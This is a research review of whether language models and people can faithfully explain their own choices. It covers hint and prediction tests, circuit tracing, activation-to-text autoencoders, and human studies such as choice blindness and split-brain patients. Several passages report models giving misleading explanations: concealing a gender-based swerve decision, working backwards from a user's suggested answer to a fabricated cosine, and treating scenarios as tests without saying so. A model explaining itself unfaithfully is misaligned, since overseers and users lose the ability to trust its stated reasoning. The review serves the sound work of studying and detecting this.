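An even simpler possibility is that the model has settled views about heart disease, for instance that chest pain during exercise matters more than cholesterol, and that these views shape both its judgments and its explanations. Its explanation of one judgment would then help predict its others, even if the model had not examined how it reached that judgment. A model with different views would write an explanation that predicted those judgments less well, even if it agreed about the patient. The outsiders also knew less than they could have. An observer who had watched the model judge a few hundred earlier patients would be a stricter comparison,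 and closer to what "equally informed" requires.

### Explanations that mislead

Explanations can help on average even if some of them are very bad. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened about 15% of the time for the smallest model and around 6% to 9% of the time for the leading ones.

In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. It never mentioned gender in its explanations.

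This is stronger evidence of a false explanation than a missing hint is. The stated principle rules out swerving in both versions, so the models can't have based both answers on it. They answered each question only once, so the result could be partly due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models mainly hide socially sensitive reasons by comparing how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it didn't. In questions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when education changed and about 1.25 times as likely when occupation changed. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

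Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether models could predict their own verdicts. A model classified a text, such as a film review it judged positive, and then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its verdict would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to see whether the verdict did change. Across ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend within the Qwen 3 family but no clear one among the leading commercial models.

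In one version of Kalyvas and colleagues' experiment, the instructions told the model to identify the main reasons for its verdict and then edit the words that expressed them. This made the explanations more plausible, since the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important. But it also made the explanations less faithful, because the edits were less likely to change the model's verdict.

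### Tracing the computation

In both designs, researchers infer what a model relied on from its behavior. In 2025, Anthropic researchers instead examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. They broke this activity into components that respond to recognizable things, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped how the components influenced one another.

The model calculated the sum in two ways at once. One used a rough lookup table to estimate it at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Combining these results gave 95, but when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method.

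The researchers also tested whether the components did what they appeared to do. The component for 6 plus 9 was active in other places, including a journal citation where the model had to produce the year 1995 from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

The model's explanation of the sum was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but the researchers found no sign of the carrying. They suggest that training shapes whatever internal method gives right answers, while the model learns to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method. If so, there is no reason to expect the model's description to match its method.

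Because the model wrote this explanation after its answer, we can learn little about chains of thought from this example. The same researchers also traced some of those. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the components involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning led to the new number instead.

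Zaman and Srivastava's defense doesn't cover this case. Besides leaving out the user's suggestion, the chain of thought presented a number as the result of a calculation the model hadn't done. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, tracing showed that the model did take the square root of 64, as it had written, and got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. So tracing can sometimes tell a false chain of thought from a true one, which counting mentions of a hint can't do.

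These examples don't show how often such cases occur, because the researchers chose ones where their method had worked. They say there were many others where it gave no satisfactory account. The maps also miss part of how a model selects which earlier words to use. In the cosine problem, for example, the maps didn't show why the model used the user's suggestion at all.

### What tracing can show in late 2026

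The field has since become less ambitious about complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described how Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms to work that could help with safety within about six to eighteen months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

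Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, their chains of thought can leave out more of their reasoning, even if every sentence in them is true. This makes it more important to examine models' internal computation.

Newer methods are designed to identify particular concepts a model uses instead of mapping its whole computation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and it would be useful to detect the intermediate step "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a tool that identifies such intermediate concepts more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary.

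*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of the model turns the activity into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. The researchers checked such findings by other methods.

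The descriptions needed checking because they are also text from a language model and could be plausible without being faithful. Training rewards reconstruction, so a description might help the other copy of the model while misleading a human reader. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity. Researchers studying self-explanation can compare the translated descriptions with the model's own account. Where the two disagree, researchers still have to alter the internal activity and see what happens to the answer.

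### Can models explain themselves at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that no experiment of this kind could find a real self-explanation. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation, in Sarkar's sense, would have to draw on the weights, training data or internal activity behind the answer, and the model's explanation can't reflect these if the model can't consult them. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the process it seems to describe, and suggests that chatbots should display a warning when users ask for an explanation.

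The addition example fits this view well, and so do some results on models' reports of their own condition, though these are not reasons for an answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible data-submission task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. They could also use a tool described as resetting their internal state. The tool did not change the task, but after using it the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. A neutral tool had less effect. The models may have been following the tool's wording, although Szeider allows that the wording may have changed some internal state that they then reported correctly.

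But Sarkar's argument depends on whether a model's explanation draws on the process that produced its answer. A model can reuse values it computed earlier in a session, so some trace of that process is available when it writes the explanation. Experiments have to test whether it uses that trace. The injected-concept experiments suggest that models sometimes detect a change in their internal activity, even when they name the wrong concept.

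An explanation can also be right without access to the process, as the example of the woman with the umbrella shows. Likewise, a model could correctly describe its usual criteria without access to the process that produced its answer. The prediction results are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-explanations contain nothing specific to the model that wrote them. But they don't show that the model inspected its own workings, so Sarkar could accept them and keep the narrower claim that models don't report their mechanisms.

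However, we can infer little about people from that narrower claim. Sarkar notes that people rarely mention psychological or neural mechanisms when they explain themselves, and that their explanations usually work well enough without them. The woman with the umbrella didn't mention her neurons, so by the standard Sarkar sets for models, she hasn't explained herself either.

### Usual criteria and one-off causes

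The hint and prediction results can both be right about the same model. A patient's age or chest pain would affect a model's answers in many cases, so an explanation that states the model's usual criteria helps predict those answers. A planted hint is an unusual feature of one question. A model could be good at stating its usual criteria but poor at identifying what influenced a particular answer. Researchers could test this by planting hints among the patient descriptions, then scoring the same explanations on whether they mention the hint and how well they help predict the model's answers, provided the model still follows hints.

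The experiments so far support only a weaker version of the premise that models explain themselves without access to what caused their answers. Models can leave out an influence that decided their answer, even one they have just mentioned in their thinking text. In at least a few traced cases, they have described a method they didn't use. But a model's explanations also contain information about its later choices that another model's explanations lack, at least for yes-or-no judgments like those about the patients. No one has shown how that information gets into the explanation, so "without access" is too strong a claim, even for models.

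## Experiments and patient studies on human explanations

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect in the stocking study by accident, after trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They saw the same effect among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns. The paper's other experiments are less famous, but some are better evidence about why people's explanations go wrong.

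### Position as a cause and as a reason

In their 2014 critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks object that position was at best a *distal* cause, one that acts through something closer to the decision. Shoppers tend to look at items one at a time, from left to right. If they compare each pair of stockings with the one before and prefer the new pair as long as it is no worse, they will end up with the last pair, because the stockings are identical. On this account, position only set the order in which shoppers judged quality, and they were right to name quality and to deny that position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her.

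The rule is a guess about what the shoppers did, since nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs this way. If they had all followed it exactly, they would all have chosen the last pair, but some chose the first. Finding the last pair no worse is also different from saying that it was better. A shopper may have come to believe, while comparing, that the last pair had a finer knit. That belief would have been false, but it would have helped produce the choice, so reporting it would have been at least partly faithful. If the shopper thought of the finer knit only when the interviewer asked for a reason, the explanation was a confabulation. The study can't separate these cases because the interviewers asked only after the choice. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

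### Causes that people miss

In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers then asked them to name a detergent, expecting this pair to bring "Tide" to mind. Over eight such questions, memorizing the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

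Some of these reasons may have been true. If 10% of students say "Tide" without the word pair and 20% say it with the pair, about half of the students in the second group who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cause the researchers had introduced.

Asking about the word pairs directly didn't make the students' reports much more trustworthy. About a third then said that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some target words nobody acknowledged an influence, and for another, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the pair had probably affected.

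People also named causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Of those whose copy described the baby's messy crib, 86% said this description increased the emotional impact. Students whose copy left it out reported practically the same impact.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a puzzle that Norman Maier used in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. They easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but most couldn't discover on their own that they could tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had struggled for several minutes, Maier walked by and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked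 how the idea had come to them, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier first showed some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint that didn't help people solve the puzzle. These participants all said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord, the hint that did help, had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that even the people who named the right hint did so by looking inward.

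Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, point out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint, while those who described it as arriving in a single step didn't remember the hint. Ericsson and Simon think that people can report only what they paid attention to, and that sudden recognition leaves no intermediate thought to report. The participants who solved the puzzle in a single step would then have had to infer where the idea came from, and a twirling weight seems a more likely source for the idea of a pendulum than a moving cord does. On this reading, Nisbett and Wilson are right about these participants, but not necessarily about those who solved the puzzle in several steps.

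### Why the comparison with outsiders matters

Examples like these show that people make mistakes about their reasons, but the cause might be poor memory, embarrassment or a confusing question. Nisbett and Wilson instead propose that people explain themselves with common-sense theories that everyone shares. If that is true, outsiders who have only heard the situation described should make the same mistakes.

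In earlier experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure were less likely to help when others could hear it too, but they persistently denied that the presence of others had affected them. Outsiders who heard about the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which pairs would work resembled the students' reports, and both had a slight negative correlation with the real effects.

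Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the most detailed comparison. They gave female participants a long file about a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. Each of four details appeared in some versions of the file but not others: that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how the details had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate the average effect of each detail by comparing the ratings of readers who had received different versions. Observers who hadn't seen the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

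The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accuracy was very low, and the observers did about equally badly. The readers' mistakes closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. If the readers had been consulting hazy memories of their own thinking, there would be no obvious reason for people without those memories to make the same mistakes. The theory therefore depends more on this comparison than on the studies of shoppers or puzzle solvers.

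The intelligence ratings are harder to interpret. Readers described the influences on them very accurately, but so did observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson explain that everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. Readers needed to be more accurate than observers to demonstrate privileged access, but the observers' accuracy left almost no room for that. The readers could have used introspection and reached the same answer that observers reached through common sense. John Adair and Barry Spinner object in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that using the similarity between the two groups as evidence against access confounds the test.

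Each correlation, including the strong one between readers and observers, is also calculated from only five influences. If we treat these five as a sample of everything that might affect such a rating, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. Because the correlations use averages, they can't show whether a particular reader knew that the spilled coffee had put her off. Other psychologists reanalyzed the applicant study soon afterwards and reported clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

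Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people predicted or explained their own responses better than observers did. They conclude that people often have privileged information about the causes of their behavior. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed for some such advantage. Someone who knows he has always loathed being slapped on the back can explain his irritation at a party better than a stranger can, even if he didn't observe how the irritation arose. He may also know what he was paying attention to and what he intended. So outperforming observers is evidence of private information, but not necessarily of access to the process that produced the response. The prediction tests on language models also left open whether the models have such access.

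### Reasons for choices people never made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental program was continuing its work. Their group had just begun one, using a card trick.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Three times per session, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

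Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. When they described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to the people who hadn't noticed anything, 84% said they would have spotted the change.

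These rates apply to people who had no reason to be suspicious. Johansson and colleagues expected that most participants would have noticed the swaps if asked to look for them. They also thought that a forced-choice question after each trial would probably have revealed more detections than waiting for people to speak up. They wanted to imitate an ordinary choice, in which nobody expects to receive the wrong thing.

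Raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. After a swap, participants were no more likely to say that they had no reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but still in only 5% of explanations.

Some explanations could apply only to the face that the participant had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair. This is clearly confabulation, because dark hair can't have been why he chose her. Other explanations fitted only the original choice. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile. The participant still seemed to remember something of her original choice, even though she hadn't noticed the swap. Many explanations, such as that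 the woman had a nice face, could have been about either photograph.

The trick falsely suggests to people that they chose the face in their hand. If they accept this, it is reasonable to look at the photograph for something attractive and mention it. They might explain a real choice in the same way, or they might remember what attracted them. Explanations of real and false choices could therefore sound equally convincing even if they came from different sources. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of their results, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful explanation is what needs proof. They couldn't test it by sorting the explanations of real choices in the same way, because the photograph in the person's hand shows the face they chose. If they say they chose a woman because she smiled, the explanation fits both the choice and the photograph.

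In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews, compared with about 20% without them. The interviews may have worked partly by helping participants remember the chosen face, so the result doesn't prove that they described their reasons correctly. But it does mean that a low detection rate in a quick experiment isn't a fixed limit on what people can know about their choices.

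It isn't clear why people miss the swaps, and the original study drew no conclusion about the mechanism. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also made the opposite mistake, confidently rejecting an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action. People may therefore check what they did as well as what they got. In the original trick, the photograph came from the side the participant had pointed to, so nothing about the action seemed wrong.

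### Explanations from a divided brain

In the card trick, the participant once knew which face they had chosen. Some patient studies are more extreme because the speaker seems never to have had the relevant information.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the band of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, speech depends on the left half. After the operation, researchers can show a picture to the right half while keeping it from the half that produces speech.

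In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. The shovel matched the snow, but P.S. explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another test, a patient stood up to leave after the researchers had shown the command "walk" to the right half of his brain. When they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the *interpreter* and located it in the left half of the brain.

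These cases have an advantage over the stocking study because the surgery gives us a reason, apart from the wrong answer, to think the speaker lacked access to the cause. P.S. didn't say that he was guessing, or that he had no idea why his left hand had chosen the shovel. His explanation is good evidence that a person can give a sincere and sensible reason without access to the real one.

Split-brain cases are much weaker evidence about people whose brains are intact. If the connection between his hemispheres had not been cut, P.S. would presumably have known about the snow and said that the shovel was for clearing it. The fact that someone may invent an explanation without the relevant information doesn't mean that people who have the information would do the same. To apply these cases to everyone, we would need to know how often the parts of an intact brain that produce speech lack information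 about the cause of a choice, and we can't learn that from patients whose connection was cut.

There are few split-brain patients, and most had lived with epilepsy for years before surgery. Their famous explanations are individual examples, which don't show how often such explanations occur. The separation between the halves of the brain may also be less complete than it first seemed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could identify what had appeared on either side of the visual field well above chance, whether they answered aloud or with either hand.

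### Thinking aloud

The shoppers, the people holding the wrong photograph and P.S. all gave their reasons after choosing. Ericsson and Simon object to grouping such answers with thinking aloud as unreliable "introspection". People who think aloud during a task can report what is in working memory at that moment. If someone asks them later, they may have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which is less reliable. If the question is about something they never paid attention to, they can only infer an answer.

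Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a harmless pill, told them it would cause symptoms such as palpitations, and then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. They accepted four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. An interviewer then told them that they had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that the participant might have got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Ericsson and Simon point out that the participants hadn't compared themselves with an average person during the experiment, so they had no memory of such a comparison to consult, and the question prompted them to come up with a theory instead.

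People can give very accurate answers to simpler questions about what they are doing. In one experiment, participants sorted illustrated cards and stated the rule they were following. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. In another, people described afterwards how they had responded in four learning problems, and their descriptions matched more than 90% of their responses.

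In these tasks people deliberately followed a rule, so the results don't tell us much about why someone prefers a face. Ericsson and Simon also accept that people leave things out when thinking aloud. Practiced skills become automatic and produce fewer thoughts to report, and people tend to fall silent when a problem becomes difficult. Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier researcher's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is reliable only "for what it positively contains".

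Thinking aloud would also be less useful if it changed the thinking it was meant to reveal. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to make people slower. But people performed better when researchers asked them to describe or explain what they were doing. Asking people for reasons during a task can therefore change their thinking, even if they then explain it accurately.

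Thinking aloud usually doesn't affect people's accuracy, whereas a language model's chain of thought can help it reach the answer. The lack of an effect in people doesn't prove that everything they say while thinking aloud is true or complete.

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than later citations suggest. They say people know a great deal about their sensations, plans and current focus of attention. They acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports by trained people who are interrupted in the middle of a decision. Their claim is about questions asked seconds or minutes afterwards. They expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, since people will forget more of what influenced them and rely more on common sense.

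### Is introspection always invention?

The psychologist Nick Chater draws a much broader conclusion in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*. He argues that people have no stable inner beliefs and desires to observe, and that the mind improvises explanations as soon as someone asks for them. According to an introduction to the essay, this makes the demand for perfectly transparent AI misguided, which is an inference from people to machines.

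Much of Chater's case rests on choice blindness. If people explained their choices by looking inward, he argues, their explanations of swapped choices should be very different from their explanations of real ones. Since people give both with equal confidence, he concludes that the explanations are improvised. But we would also expect equal confidence if people sometimes remember their reasons and sometimes invent them without noticing the difference. For example, one participant was holding the swapped photograph, of a solemn woman, when she said she had chosen the woman for her smile, so that reason didn't come from the photograph in her hand.

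The evidence gives Chater some support on a narrower point, that at least some preferences are less settled than they feel and that believing one has made a choice can help create a preference for it. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered a swapped choice as their own, and Vogel and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting an outcome changed people's later preferences. This is easier to accept for a choice between two strangers' faces than for a person's political views or choice of career, which the card trick didn't test.

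Thinking aloud is a more serious problem for the claim that introspection is always an illusion. Someone who states a rule and then follows it thousands of times isn't just inventing a story afterwards. Chater could reply that the rule was in working memory at the time and needn't reflect any lasting belief. He could then keep the claim about hidden beliefs, but he would have to accept that people can report some of their current thoughts correctly. People can sometimes report more than their current thoughts. Adam Morris and colleagues have found that people report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different features of an option.

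People are very accurate when they state a rule they are deliberately following, and much less accurate when asked afterwards about an influence they never noticed. Asking whether language models explain themselves as badly as people do therefore makes little sense unless we specify which kind of human explanation we mean.

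## Reports of decision weights: one method used on people and models

Researchers have tested one kind of self-explanation in nearly the same way in people and language models. The person or model makes a series of choices between products, then says how much each feature mattered. The researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counted, then compare that with the report.

### Recovering weights from choices

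Suppose a woman is looking for a home to rent, and the homes differ in size, kitchen quality, natural light and nearby traffic. Her *decision weight* for a feature is a number for how much that feature counts in her choices. (The word has nothing to do with the internal weights of a language model.) In the simplest account, she gives each home a score by multiplying its value on each feature by her weight for that feature and adding up the results:

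V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each x runs from 0 for the lowest value on offer to 1 for the highest. If the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a 2,500-square-foot home has an x of 0.75 for size.

Suppose her weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen. Home A has 2,500 square feet (a value of 0.75) and a poor kitchen (0.25). Home B has 1,500 square feet (0.25) and the best kitchen available (1). The homes have the same light and traffic, so those features don't affect the comparison. The weighted values for size and kitchen add up to 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B.

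People aren't perfectly consistent, so the account turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(V_A − V_B))),

where b says how closely her choices follow the scores. If b is 10, she will choose home A about 90% of the time.

The researchers see only her choices, so they estimate her weights from them. A computer searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. One choice is very little evidence, but if she repeatedly gives up a good kitchen for a slightly larger home, only a large weight on size will fit.

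Then they ask her how much each feature mattered. Suppose the results look like this:

| Feature | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Light | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Traffic | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The correlation between the two columns is high, at 0.83, even though she wrongly thinks that the kitchen mattered more than size. Much of her score comes from knowing that traffic is a drawback, which any stranger could have guessed. Without the traffic row, the correlation drops to 0.51. A high correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well an outsider would have done.

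### People choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that used this method with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine features. Two of these studies used hypothetical homes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would ask about it later.

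The correlation between fitted and reported weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three gave.

About half the people choosing homes seem to have based their decisions on a single feature, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. Leaving such people out changes the averages little, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

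The other 421 people were observers. Each observer went through all 100 choices of one earlier participant, seeing the same options and pressing the button that the participant had pressed, and then reported what they thought the participant's weights were. Observers, unlike choosers, earned a bonus for accuracy, but they still scored 0.17 lower than the choosers for homes and 0.25 lower for films, averaging about 0.63 and 0.32. The information they had was also much closer to the choosers' than it was for Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who hadn't seen what they were asked about.

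Choosers still knew things about themselves from before the study, such as how much they had hated living in a cramped apartment. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. The second finding is weak evidence, since people of the same age and background can have very different preferences. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out prior self-knowledge as the explanation. They suggest using a subtle visual cue to change how people choose, then checking whether people can report the change, which they couldn't know about from past experience.

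People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features. Morris and colleagues asked about three shortcuts: deciding on one feature alone, giving equal weight to every feature considered, and noting which option was better on each feature but not by how much. Only 35% and 36% of people choosing homes, and 47% of those choosing films, were right about all three. Guessing would have been right about one time in six. The test was strict because one mistake counted as failure. The researchers' analysis identified the right shortcuts for only 80% to 90% of simulated choosers, so even people with perfect insight would have appeared to make some mistakes. Still, many people seem to have known which features mattered to them without knowing how they had combined them. Critics of the stocking study made the same distinction between what causes a decision and how a person reaches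 it.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread must be noise, since each person's correlation comes from only nine features. None of the traits the researchers tested reliably predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability and people's own opinion of how well they understood themselves.

None of this conflicts with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues showed participants every feature in a table, whereas nobody told the shoppers that position might matter. The fitted models had no weight for position, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. If position affected some of the remaining choices, the analysis would have treated its influence as noise. The high scores are evidence that people can report the influence of features they know they are considering.

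### Language models with invented preferences

In 2025 Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues adapted the method for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that are now well behind the leading ones. They gave the models preferences that nobody could guess, because a model choosing homes by its existing preferences could have reported what most people care about and often been right about itself.

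They made up 100 characters, each with something to choose, such as Macbeth looking for a condo. Each character got random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options, so Macbeth might prefer small, dark condos. They then *fine-tuned* the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, here 5,000 choices that followed the weights. The weights did not appear in these examples.

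The models learned the preferences well. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the weights fitted to their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighted each feature. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they hadn't trained into them, with choices such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal. For these characters, the fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

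The models had evidently learned something general. But without random weights, this last test makes it harder to tell self-knowledge from a good guess. A model's untrained choices for Jean Valjean presumably follow common sense, and so would a good guess about them. The training may have made the models better at turning common sense into numbers without improving their access to how they choose.

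Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini, without giving them any preferences. Each model chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, then named the most important of four features. Weights fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its later ones, so the choices were far from random. But the models named the feature with the most influence, according to these weights, only 61.0% of the time.

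In some mismatches, the two most influential features were nearly tied. The model and the fitted weights disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where those two features were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But other mismatches seem to have been real mistakes. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one feature at a time from the question. Removing the feature that was most influential according to the fitted weights changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the feature the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time.

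Their experiment had no observers, so it can't show whether the models knew more about their choices than an observer would. In many of the questions, only one or two features favored the chosen option, so an observer who saw the choice and named one of those features would often have been right too.

### Do trained models match people?

Plunkett and colleagues remark that their trained models are about as accurate as people, citing a human correlation of about 0.80, but the two figures measure slightly different things. The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the model figure comes from pooling the features of all the characters.

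Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model's real weights for one character are 60, 70 and 80, and it reports 80, 70 and 60. For another character, the real weights are −60, −70 and −80, and it reports −80, −70 and −60. The reports reverse the order of importance for both characters, so the correlation for each character is −1. But the correlation across all six weights is 0.97, because the reported weights are positive for the character who likes these features and negative for the one who dislikes them.

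With random weights the difference should be much smaller, and it could go in either direction. Morris and colleagues also analyzed all their participants' weights together, which is closer to the analysis used on the models, though not identical. This gave 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. The trained models did at least as well as people by this measure, but people choosing homes look better than the models by the other one. Models and people may match, but these numbers aren't enough to establish that they do.

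The tasks also differed. The models answered for characters and the people for themselves, though this may not matter much, since Plunkett and colleagues later got similar results without characters. The models' task was harder in one respect, because they reported in new sessions that contained none of their choices, whereas people had just made 100 choices and could think back over them. But the models reached 0.74 and 0.75 only after the researchers trained them on dozens of examples of correct reports, and the people were given no such examples. The models' scores before that training, 0.54 and 0.50, are arguably fairer to compare with people's.

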